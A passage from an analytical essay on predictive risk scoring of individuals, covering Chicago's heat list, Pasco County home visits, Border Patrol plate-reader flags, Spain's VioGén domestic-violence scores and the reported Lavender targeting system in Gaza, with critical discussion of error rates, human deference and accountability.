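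The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) gives McDaniel's account of what happened next. Officers hung around the shop where he worked and questioned his managers about him. They had the owner open a safe, found a little marijuana inside and charged McDaniel with possession. He appeared in a German documentary about predictive policing, hoping to clear his name, but the film crew made people more suspicious. Some men he knew asked him whether he was a snitch. A day or two later, someone shot him in the knee from a passing car, and a person connected with the gunman told him a lot of people didn't believe his story. In August 2020, two gunmen ambushed him in an alley near his home. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* quotes The Verge's description of surveillance video showing that attack.

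The Verge could not confirm the first shooting in police records, because McDaniel doesn't remember the date and the department wouldn't discuss his case. But the 2013 article makes his explanation more credible. He was already worried about being taken for an informer a month after the visit, so he didn't come up with that explanation after the shooting. It is less clear how much the visit was to blame, since the film crew may have done as much harm as the police. McDaniel also lived in one of the most violent parts of Chicago, where someone might have shot him anyway.

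Anyone scoring the list's predictions would count the one about McDaniel as correct. But if his account is right, the prediction was self-fulfilling, because he was shot as a result of the police acting on it.

Jacobi Herring, 21, was on the list too, and the forecast was right about him. He was shot dead that August while walking home from a party in the South Chicago neighbourhood. Nobody had used the forecast to help him. Police had so far contacted listed people only in Austin, so a visit can't have caused his death. Four people once arrested with him were also on the list, and another had been killed in March. His father said he and Herring often talked about the danger.

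### Scores for 399,000 people

Later versions covered far more people. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the previous four years received one, even if the arrest was not for violence or did not lead to a conviction. People who had been shot but never arrested received none, because the police had no identification numbers for them, so the scores missed some obvious likely victims.

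The inputs now included age at the latest arrest, times shot or assaulted, and arrests for drugs, weapons and violence. The score was supposed to estimate a person's chance of being the victim or the offender in a shooting during the next 18 months. But the department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so for almost a year officers saw forecasts for a period that had already ended. Showing an expiry date next to each score would have helped them notice this.

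Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people who had one were confirmed gang members, but a district commander thought about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was in a gang. A reviewer who believes that a score proves gang membership can't do much to correct it. The only training material for commanders described version three of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training.

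All sworn officers could look up the scores, and from March 2015 the scores appeared in arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read. Under the department's rules, people who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to choose people for targeted busts. By then, an arrest that led to no conviction could raise someone's score, and the score could make their next arrest more serious.

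The department shut the programme down in November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five.

### Home visits in Pasco County

In *Targeted* (2020), Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi investigated for the Tampa Bay Times a sheriff's programme in Pasco County, Florida, that relied mainly on home visits. The sheriff's office ranked people by their criminal histories, adding points for arrests, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges, and for simply being a suspect. Analysts chose names from the ranking, and deputies visited those people at home repeatedly, usually without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime. The programme targeted almost 1,000 people in five years.

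One of them was a 15-year-old whose only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles. He already had a juvenile probation officer, but deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months. At other homes, deputies wrote tickets for long grass or missing house numbers, and sometimes arrested relatives of the person on the list. A former deputy described the instruction as "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

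A forecast is almost bound to come true under these conditions, because deputies who visited 21 times looking for a violation would find one in most households. An arrest during a visit could then add to the score that had prompted the visit. If the family moved to another county instead, Pasco's crime figures might improve even though no one had become less likely to offend.

The sheriff, Chris Nocco, defended the programme as a way to reduce bias by relying on objective data, and his office pointed to a fall in burglaries and thefts since it began in 2011. But the reporters found that property crime had fallen about as much in nearby jurisdictions, so the local drop isn't good evidence that the visits worked. The general idea is still plausible, because a small number of people commit a large share of thefts, and deputies who monitor them may prevent some.

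Four residents sued. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled for $105,000 and admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights.

### Trips to the border and back

Unlike McDaniel, who knew he was on a list, American drivers whose journeys are flagged as suspicious by software may never find out. Tau and Burke (2025) investigated one such programme for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*. Roadside cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Border Patrol agents review the results and may ask local police to stop a car.

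Unlike Chicago's scores, these flags can be checked, because a search shows whether the car contains drugs. But most of the harm comes from the search itself, and agents deciding whether it is worthwhile have only the journey as evidence. Tau and Burke couldn't establish how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. Many innocent people also make short trips to the border region, such as those who work there.

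Alek Schott was one of them. In 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and drove home the next day. Federal agents knew about the hotel, and knew that he had met a female colleague there in the morning and driven with her to a meeting. At the Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies stopped him near San Antonio, held him by the road for more than an hour and searched his car. They found nothing. If the agents knew it was a business meeting, they already had a good explanation for the trip, but having the car searched was easier for them than considering that explanation.

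In February 2025, a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's pickup for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, after the Border Patrol had said the vehicle might contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo delivered parcels to families in Mexico for a small trucking company. He agreed to a search. The officer found no contraband, but did find several thousand dollars in cash and arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. His employer said the money came from customers, who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors filed no charges and eventually gave up trying to keep the money and the truck, but the employer estimates spending $20,000 on lawyers.

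The search found no evidence for the Border Patrol's original suspicion, but the officer then treated the cash as grounds for a different one. A check is useful only if it can end an investigation, which this search apparently couldn't do.

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to disrupt criminal networks and that strict policies, federal law and the Constitution govern their use. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency asking for details.

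The method is also spreading to other police. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025), the ACLU's Jay Stanley described how Flock, a company with a national network of plate cameras, had begun to offer software that picks out suspicious movements. Police had traditionally used such cameras to find cars they were already looking for, such as stolen ones. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* summarises a further ACLU report by Stanley, dated 26 October 2026. One woman says that an officer stopped her on a cross-country drive because his system had flagged her movements. Stanley expects such software to catch far more innocent people than wrongdoers. He is very likely right, because smugglers are so rare among drivers, unless the patterns are much more distinctive than the ones that caught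 Schott.

### How a traffic violation hides a prediction

Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that the beauty of the Texas traffic code is the "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because a wall separates the official reason for the stop from the real one. An agent sends a tip, in Schott's case through a WhatsApp group. A deputy finds the car, waits for the driver to speed or forget to signal, and writes up the violation. Babb said he would add the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge", which shows he had a tip without revealing who sent it or why.

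In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a real traffic violation justifies a stop, whatever the officer's other motives. A judge reviewing the stop can therefore ask whether the driver was speeding without considering whether his journey was suspicious. The driver might still object that the police held him longer than a speeding ticket takes, which they may not do without reasonable suspicion of something else. But he can hardly challenge a prediction he has never heard of, and if he agrees to a search, as Gutierrez Lugo did, he may have little left to challenge.

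Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its plate readers. Babb deleted the WhatsApp group from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages for his lawsuit. In another set of chats, a participant had turned on disappearing messages.

The same practice makes the error count unreliable. Suppose the software flags 100 cars and deputies find drugs in ten. Those ten drivers face charges, and the agency can report ten seizures. The other 90 drivers leave with a warning about their speed or window tint, and the records don't distinguish them from anyone else warned for a traffic violation. Anyone who later adds up the results will find ten successes and no failures. The agents who chose the cars may not hear about the 90 either, so they can't learn from them.

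This may explain why people inside the system disagree so widely about how well it works. A former agent in California claimed an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. After searching Schott's car, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers take that as an admission that most of the department's searches find nothing, though it was an offhand remark, not a count. All three men could be sincere. A deputy could settle the matter by recording whether a tip prompted each stop and what he found.

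### A partial match in Minnesota

Plate readers also make a simpler kind of mistake, a faulty match rather than a wrong forecast. Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, wrote in The Drive about a stop in Minnesota in 2026 that followed a partial match with his number plate. The match reportedly counted for more than the car's vehicle identification number, which came back clean and could have corrected the error on the spot.

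The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that represents Schott and represented the Pasco residents, found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which plate-reader errors led police to stop innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at people before realising the mistake. The true share is probably lower, because the firm collected these cases from news reports and court records, and reporters are more likely to cover stops in which police draw guns. The cases came to light because a plate reader's error leaves something definite to discover, such as a wrong digit. The cameras recorded Schott's journey correctly, so there was no such error to find.

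### Whether to leave a person's future open

Better data and more careful officers could fix much of this. Some critics think police and other officials should be wary of acting on forecasts about individuals even then.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, examines systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do and make decisions about them based on the prediction. It sets out seven objections that recur across fields. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. In Chicago, for example, knowing that Herring was in danger was not enough to know whether a police visit, a job or a bus ticket out of the neighbourhood would have kept him alive. Another is that the data often measure something other than what officials care about, as when arrests stand in for violence. A third is that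 people have little chance to contest such decisions. These objections are mostly practical, and a defender could answer that a good enough programme would overcome them.

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argues that a person can always be computed in more than one way, so no single profile, however accurate, settles who he is. One model rated McDaniel by his link to a dead friend. Another might have used his job and his young daughter and reached a different estimate. Hildebrandt wants people who make decisions with such models to let their results be challenged with rival models of the same person. A police force could do a modest version of this by asking a second analyst to make the best case against flagging each person.

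In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), the political geographer Louise Amoore argues that an algorithm reduces many possible readings of a situation to a single output that somebody can act on. The output no longer shows the doubts about which data to use and how much weight to give them. Amoore wants to keep those doubts visible. She doesn't think placing a human reviewer at the end of the process is enough, because by then the system has already narrowed what the reviewer can see.

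Suppose a forecast were as accurate as anyone could hope, and 90 of every 100 people it named would commit a serious assault within a year. The police still couldn't tell which ten would not. The other 90 haven't assaulted anyone when the officers arrive, and some might change their minds, perhaps because of the visit. Punishing all 100 would treat a choice as already made. It would also weaken each person's reason to choose well, since they would be punished either way. This seems to me the main argument for treating people as undetermined, and it applies even when the forecast is good.

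But a doctor who treats someone for a 90% risk of a stroke doesn't insult him by denying that his future is open. The patient benefits and can refuse. So the argument is much stronger against burdens such as searches, harsher charges and 21 visits from deputies than against help. If the police had offered Herring a safe place to stay, they would not have wronged him by believing the forecast. Spain, for example, uses risk scores to decide how to protect women from violent partners. Saunders and colleagues similarly note that false positives matter less if the response is benign and cheap. But officials may be poor judges of what is benign. The visit to McDaniel included an offer of help, and by his own account it nearly got him killed. An outreach worker in ordinary clothes might have made the same offer without two officers on the porch.

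Defenders of prediction reply that police can't watch everybody and must choose somehow. Saunders and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michael Tonry, who argues that prediction is less troubling in policing than elsewhere in criminal justice because resources are scarce and an impartial judge will review the case before anyone is punished. Resources are scarce, but police can allocate them without a list of names. They can send patrols to places with many recent shootings, and the research that Saunders and colleagues review finds that programmes aimed at places have had the most success. These patrols burden the people who live there, as ShotSpotter's critics point out, but they don't mark any one of them as a future gunman. Review by a judge is no safeguard in whisper stops, because the judge sees a speeding ticket. It also does little for someone who is searched and released, since he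 will probably never appear before a judge.

The stronger reply is that officers prejudged people long before they had software. A former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that agents had always developed a hunch about a car and then found a legal reason to stop it, and that the plate programme was a more sophisticated version of this. An agent's hunch may be as unfair as any algorithm, and it can be openly prejudiced. Removing the software would bring back the hunches, and there is little reason to expect them to be better.

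A hunch is more limited, though, because it usually belongs to one officer, who may have forgotten it by the following week. Chicago's scores covered nearly 400,000 people, stayed up for years and were visible to every officer in the department. But a formal prediction can be checked. RAND could compare the people on Chicago's list with people who weren't on it, and nobody could have done the same for the private suspicions of several thousand officers. When police stop a driver because of a prediction but give a broken tail light as the reason, they keep the software's reach but lose the advantage of a prediction that others can check.

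## Spain's VioGén: when officers accept a low risk score

A woman who reports a violent husband is usually asking for police attention, unlike Robert McDaniel in Chicago, and the worst mistake a prediction system can make about her is to rate her as safe. Spain's VioGén system estimates how likely she is to be attacked again, and the police ration protection largely by the result. If her score is too low, she may get a list of phone numbers when she needs a patrol.

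Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the order that contains the current rules, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

### From the interview to the patrol

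The officer handling the complaint, rather than the victim, fills in a questionnaire. In 2022 it had 35 questions, such as whether the threats had escalated in the past six months and whether the man abused drugs or alcohol. The officer is supposed to check the victim's answers against witnesses, relatives and documents, and to mark as few items as possible "don't know". The police must complete an assessment before the victim leaves the station, but they can redo it for up to 72 hours, until they send the case to court.

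Software then combines the answers using a fixed formula, with no machine learning, and assigns a risk level. Each level comes with compulsory police measures and a deadline for the next assessment. The case numbers below are from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

| Level | Main measures added at this level | Next assessment within | Active cases, 31 October 2025 |
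|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days with a court order, 90 without | 89,006 |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional patrols at her home and work | 30 days | 14,753 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man, request for a tracking device | 7 days | 988 |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours | 23 |

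Until 2025 there was a fifth level below low, called *no apreciado* and usually translated as "negligible".

Officers may raise the risk level VioGén assigns but not lower it. The same was true before 2025, according to Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers at two universities in Valencia. The rule lets officers correct ratings that are too low, which are the mistakes most dangerous to the woman. But an overrated case takes patrols away from somebody else, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Police reassess high-risk cases within a week, which limits the effect of rating a woman too high. A woman wrongly rated as low risk may wait two or three months for her next assessment.

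The current wording also restricts when officers can raise a risk level. They may do so based on signs that the questionnaire doesn't cover, but the wording doesn't clearly allow it when an officer simply thinks the formula gives too little weight to a beating.

### What 95% agreement means

Officials told The New York Times that officers accept the score about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). The figure goes back to a 2014 study. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by Eticas, a group that studies algorithms, cites that study and concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system.

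Officers may be deferring too readily to VioGén, but the share of scores they accept can't show whether they are. Suppose VioGén rates 1,000 women as low risk and 50 of them are in much greater danger than that. An excellent officer would raise the scores of those 50 and accept the other 950, or 95%. A poor officer might also accept 95% but choose the 50 scores to raise more or less at random, and so catch only two or three of the women in danger.

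The one-way rule makes the figure even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, and this presumably counts as agreement. An officer who goes back and corrects an answer may also change the score without overriding it.

Researchers could get better evidence by following women whose scores officers raised and comparing them with similar women whose scores were left unchanged. If the first group suffered more attacks despite the extra protection, the officers had probably noticed something the formula missed. If it suffered fewer, the protection may have worked, or the officers may have picked women who were already in little danger. Where the officer who takes a complaint depends mainly on who is on shift, researchers could separate these explanations by comparing women whose officers often raise scores with women whose officers rarely do. There is field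 evidence that staff in another service can spot wrong scores, but it doesn't establish that Spanish police officers can.

The legal scholar Lucana Estévez Mendoza, cited by Eticas, suggests that officers question the system less when they are busier. If the records confirmed this, it would be much stronger evidence of deference than the 95% acceptance rate, because victims aren't safer when officers are busy.

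Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the score. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, recommends this. It would take seconds after an interview and give the ministry a record of disagreements in both directions, including those that the one-way rule now hides.

### Lobna Hemid's seven weeks

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband, Bouthaer el Banaisati, smashed a wooden shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid and beat her with a piece of it. Neighbours heard her screams, and the couple's four children were at home. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer went through the VioGén questionnaire with her, the system rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the score. She went home without further protection, and her husband was released the next day after a night in custody.

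The police have not released the completed questionnaire, so the public doesn't know which answers produced the score. According to a separate police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Her neighbours told The New York Times that the police never interviewed them. The police also didn't interview administrators at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble. These interviews would have taken little effort, but they might not have changed the score, since Hemid had already described regular beatings.

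A few days later she obtained a restraining order. Family and friends say that el Banaisati largely ignored it, moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her court-appointed lawyer for help and says he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". About seven weeks after the beating, el Banaisati stabbed her to death and then killed himself. She was 32 and was due in court the next day to file for divorce.

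By then the score was probably out of date. One questionnaire item is whether the woman has told the man in the past six months that she intends to leave him. Another, listed in the police's *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), is whether he has broken a court order. The true answers to both may well have changed since January.

Under the timetable then in force, police had 60 days to reassess a woman rated low risk, and Hemid died after about 49, so they may have met every deadline. The 2025 protocol improves on this. If a court grants a restraining order, police must reassess even a low-risk woman within 15 days of the first assessment, and they must repeat the initial questionnaire if the man breaches the order. But police must first learn of the breach. If the lawyer's remark was reported correctly, the low score discouraged the family from passing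 on information that could have raised it.

### Errors in the answers

Police can answer some of the questions from their own files, such as whether the man has a criminal record. For others, such as whether he has attacked other people or animals in the past year, they often depend on the victim, who may not know or may be afraid to say.

A woman from a village in southern Spain, whom The New York Times calls Luz, was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything, partly because she knew some of the officers. VioGén repeatedly rated her as low risk. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Whoever interviewed her was best placed to catch the earlier error, because the recorded answers matched what she had said and a supervisor reviewing them would probably have found nothing wrong.

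Fear of losing the right to stay in Spain can have the same effect, and so can poor Spanish, since a mistranslated "no" looks like any other "no" on the questionnaire. (Hemid was born in Morocco but had learned Spanish, and there are no reports of a language problem in her interview.) The 2025 protocol tells officers to use a private room, ask open questions, allow silences, avoid a time limit where possible, and arrange help for women who have difficulty with Spanish. This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow when about 20 new cases arrive every day in Seville alone, according to a commander there.

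A long interview does not guarantee an accurate risk score. In 2016 police near Seville interviewed Stefany González Escarraman for about five hours after her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

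The judge was supposed to be a check on the police assessment. But the police questionnaire, at least in its 2020 version, includes the man's criminal record, so the judge may have counted the same fact twice. Escarraman's family won a case against the state in 2020. Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* evidently discusses the same case, in which Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay compensation.

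AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes how another judge refused Itziar P.'s request to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters, partly because police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls. VioGén was built to estimate the danger to the woman, so a low score was weak evidence that her children were safe with him.

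VioGén can also underestimate a woman's risk if she doesn't report new attacks after her first complaint. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that women born abroad were overrepresented at the lowest risk levels. The ministry says this is because these women report fewer new attacks after their first complaint. The researchers ask whether they really suffer fewer attacks or just go back to the police less often. If they just go back less often, a formula based on reported attacks will underestimate their danger.

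They point out that women born abroad were killed by a partner or former partner after reporting abuse at about five times the rate of women born in Spain. This is worrying, but it doesn't settle the question, because the rates are based on all women in each group, not just those who had reported abuse, and women born abroad report it more often. A better test would compare how often women with the same score in each group were later killed or seriously hurt.

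### Fifty-five of 98 victims

The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that others were committed by a different partner.

Those objections are reasonable, but the 56% has a more basic problem as a measure of error. In 2024, 83% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If the scores had no predictive value, about 83% of the women killed should have come from those levels. On these figures, women with higher scores were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ones, despite receiving more protection. The calculation is crude, because the killings took place over many years and the 83% comes from only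 one of them.

The scores look less accurate in an older count. Martínez Garay and colleagues list risk levels for 81 women killed between 2007 and 2016, and 64 of them (79%) were at the two lowest levels. That would be little better than chance if cases were spread across the risk levels then as they were in 2024. The two counts may differ because they cover different years, or because one uses a woman's first score and the other her last. But the same researchers report that in 2013–15 the share of cases ending in murder rose from 0.01% at the bottom of the scale to 0.32% near the top. The scores probably do separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, though far too weakly for anyone to assume that a woman with a low score is safe.

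According to the ministry, about 14% of women rated "low" risk reported being harmed again, as did 8% of those rated "negligible". A one-in-seven chance of another attack is low only compared with the risk to other women who have reported abuse, and the labels make this easy to forget. An officer who saw "14%" on the screen instead of "low" might hesitate to send a woman home with a list of phone numbers.

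Of the 990 women killed by current or former partners since 2007, 743 had never been assessed because nobody had reported the abuse to the police, so no risk score could have helped them.

### The ministry's evidence and the critics

The ministry says it is an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women. It cites two figures: only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed, and repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. The first figure shows that killings are rare, but it could be just as low if the system gave every woman the same score. The second is stronger evidence, but other things also changed over those years, including how many women reported abuse and how the courts treated it. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, says its effectiveness remains unclear.

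The developers have also tested a separate scale, introduced in 2019, that flags cases with a risk of very serious or lethal violence. According to Martínez Garay and colleagues, the developers' 2021 study put the scale's sensitivity, the share of such cases it would flag, at about 80%. About 16 women a year are killed after reporting abuse, so it would flag at best 13 of them. But it had flagged about 11,000 cases in 2024, or about 846 for each of those 13 women.

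Martínez Garay and colleagues conclude that such a flag can justify more police protection but not locking up 846 men to prevent one murder. That seems right, provided there are enough officers. The researchers also think that VioGén works reasonably well and that no algorithm can reasonably be expected to prevent every killing.

Eticas is more critical, and its main complaint is about secrecy. It approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after asking a member of parliament for help. It then offered a free, confidential internal audit, which never took place. In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence. The two groups interviewed survivors, lawyers and campaign groups, but had no access to the algorithm or its data, and Eticas admits that its methods could not be conclusive. The BBC's *Police algorithm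 said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the audit identified 71 women who were killed between 2003 and 2021 after reporting abuse. As with the 98, a list of victims alone isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

A Spanish statute of 2015 requires oversight, including audits, of fully automated decisions by public bodies. VioGén falls outside it because an officer can change the score. Eticas argues that VioGén should face an independent audit anyway, because officers keep its scores 95% of the time. It also notes that most of the published studies come from people who helped to develop VioGén or have ties to the ministry or the police. Their results may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the data.

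In 2024, three women were killed within 24 hours, one of whom VioGén had rated as low risk. The interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, said afterwards that he still had "absolute confidence" in the system. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create it, was more modest and said that neither the system nor human judgement would ever be perfect.

### VioGén 2

The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and its accompanying protocol took effect in mid-2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2* (2025). Between those dates, police recorded the case of a woman named Lina, who had reported threats by her former partner. VioGén rated her risk as medium, and three weeks later she was killed, allegedly by him (dates from NDTV's *Police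 Algorithm Said Woman Faces 'Medium' Risk, She Was Killed Weeks Later* (2025)). A medium rating brings only occasional patrols, so a woman rated above the lowest level can still be without police protection for most of the day.

The new protocol abolishes the "negligible" level. The ministry acknowledges that the name was wrong for some cases in which women later suffered serious attacks. Police must now tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which lets her point out wrong or missing answers. The system also sends judges and prosecutors a warning when the answers suggest that a case could turn lethal or that children are in danger, and a warning about children might have helped Itziar P.'s daughters.

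In October 2025, 85% of active cases were at low risk, compared with 83% at the two lowest levels the year before. So the new label has not moved a larger share of women to the levels that bring patrols. These counts don't show whether the revised scores are more accurate, because that depends on how many of the 89,006 women at low risk are attacked again.

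## Military targeting: Lavender in Gaza and the 2021 Kabul drone strike

Spanish police reassess even low-risk women within about three months, so they can sometimes correct a wrong score, but a reviewer who approves an air strike on the wrong person can't undo it. The best-known military case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli army reportedly used to choose people to bomb in Gaza. The army disputes most of that account. The US military has admitted that it killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 after watching one car for eight hours. In its published findings, it doesn't mention a score from any prediction system.

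### What six officers said

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system, without naming Lavender, in which changing phones every few months could raise a person's score. That clue would be much less useful in a war, when, as one officer said, Palestinians "change phones all the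 time".

At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants.

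A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He mainly checked that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

B. also defended the system. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement. But people still set the score threshold and decided how many civilians a strike could kill, and they had lived through the same attack.

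### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a statement to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It said the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions.

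The IDF also says in the statement that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target's military value and of the expected harm to civilians, and that it doesn't strike when that harm would be excessive. It denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

| | Officers' account | Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores nearly everyone in Gaza | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
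| Status of the people marked | Targets, unless a brief check ruled them out | Not confirmed as people the army may attack |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target is male | Independent examination by an analyst |
| Civilian deaths | A preset limit for each junior militant | An individual assessment for each target |

Much of the denial describes what the army's rules require, and that description could be accurate even if officers didn't follow the rules. But the two accounts still conflict, because the officers said the army itself had approved the shortcut.

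In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had first used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army has no predictive system. It makes the officers' description of the technology more believable, but it doesn't corroborate their account of 20-second reviews.

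Fortune (2024) said it couldn't verify the officers' claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

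The army could clarify much of this by publishing how long analysts spent on each person and how many people they rejected. As with VioGén, frequent agreement with Lavender would prove little by itself. But if a tenth of Lavender's list was wrong and analysts rejected almost nobody, they can't have examined each target properly.

### What a 20-second check can catch

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish the job in under three eight-hour days. If 10% of the list was wrong, it included 3,700 people who should not have been on it. (The list kept changing, and the officers didn't say that the army reviewed or bombed everyone on it.)

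The 10% error rate is a share of the people marked, not of everyone scored, and it is probably too low. B. said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that this made police and civil defence workers targets. Suppose the original list had 30,000 people, 10% of them marked by mistake, and a lower threshold added 7,000 more, half of them by mistake. The list would then contain 6,500 errors, or about 18%.

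The sample check also measured links to Hamas rather than membership of its military wing. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said its training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the people who checked the sample used the term just as loosely, they counted some civilians as correct identifications.

According to the officers, the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so checking a target's sex can catch women listed by mistake, but it can't show whether the software has wrongly marked a man. If a fifth of the 3,700 errors were women (a made-up figure), a perfect check would remove 740 people and leave 2,960 wrongly marked men, about 8% of the remaining list.

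Some of the mistakes the officers described were of this second kind. A militant might give his phone to his son, his brother or another man, and the army would bomb that man's home. Lavender also sometimes marked militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Human Rights Watch (2024) asks whether phone location data alone is accurate enough for targeted strikes.

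An officer who was listening only for a male voice would know the answer within seconds, so more time would not have helped him. He needed a different check, such as comparing the voice with an older recording of the named man, which might show that the phone had changed hands.

Review time is therefore only a partial measure of scrutiny. A very short review rules out some checks, since nobody can read a file of intercepted messages and check an address in 20 seconds. If B. described his work accurately, it can't have been the independent examination that the IDF says its rules require. But a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. Three people at Kenwood High School needed only two minutes to reject a false gun alert.

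An officer who defended the quick checks said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", using the army's term for establishing that someone is a militant. He thought only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time. Analysts were short of time because the army had previously used a long process for a few dozen people and now had tens of thousands to check. But a hundred analysts working 12-hour days could spend an hour on each of 37,000 people in about a month. If an hour were enough to settle each case, they would find one wrongly marked person for every ten hours of work. Some real militants would go on fighting in the meantime. That is a serious harm, but it is hard to believe that the delay and ten hours of an analyst's time outweigh the harm of bombing the wrong family's home.

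### Decisions made before the review

Even an excellent reviewer would have had little to decide. According to the officers, commanders had already made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, and someone had chosen the threshold score.

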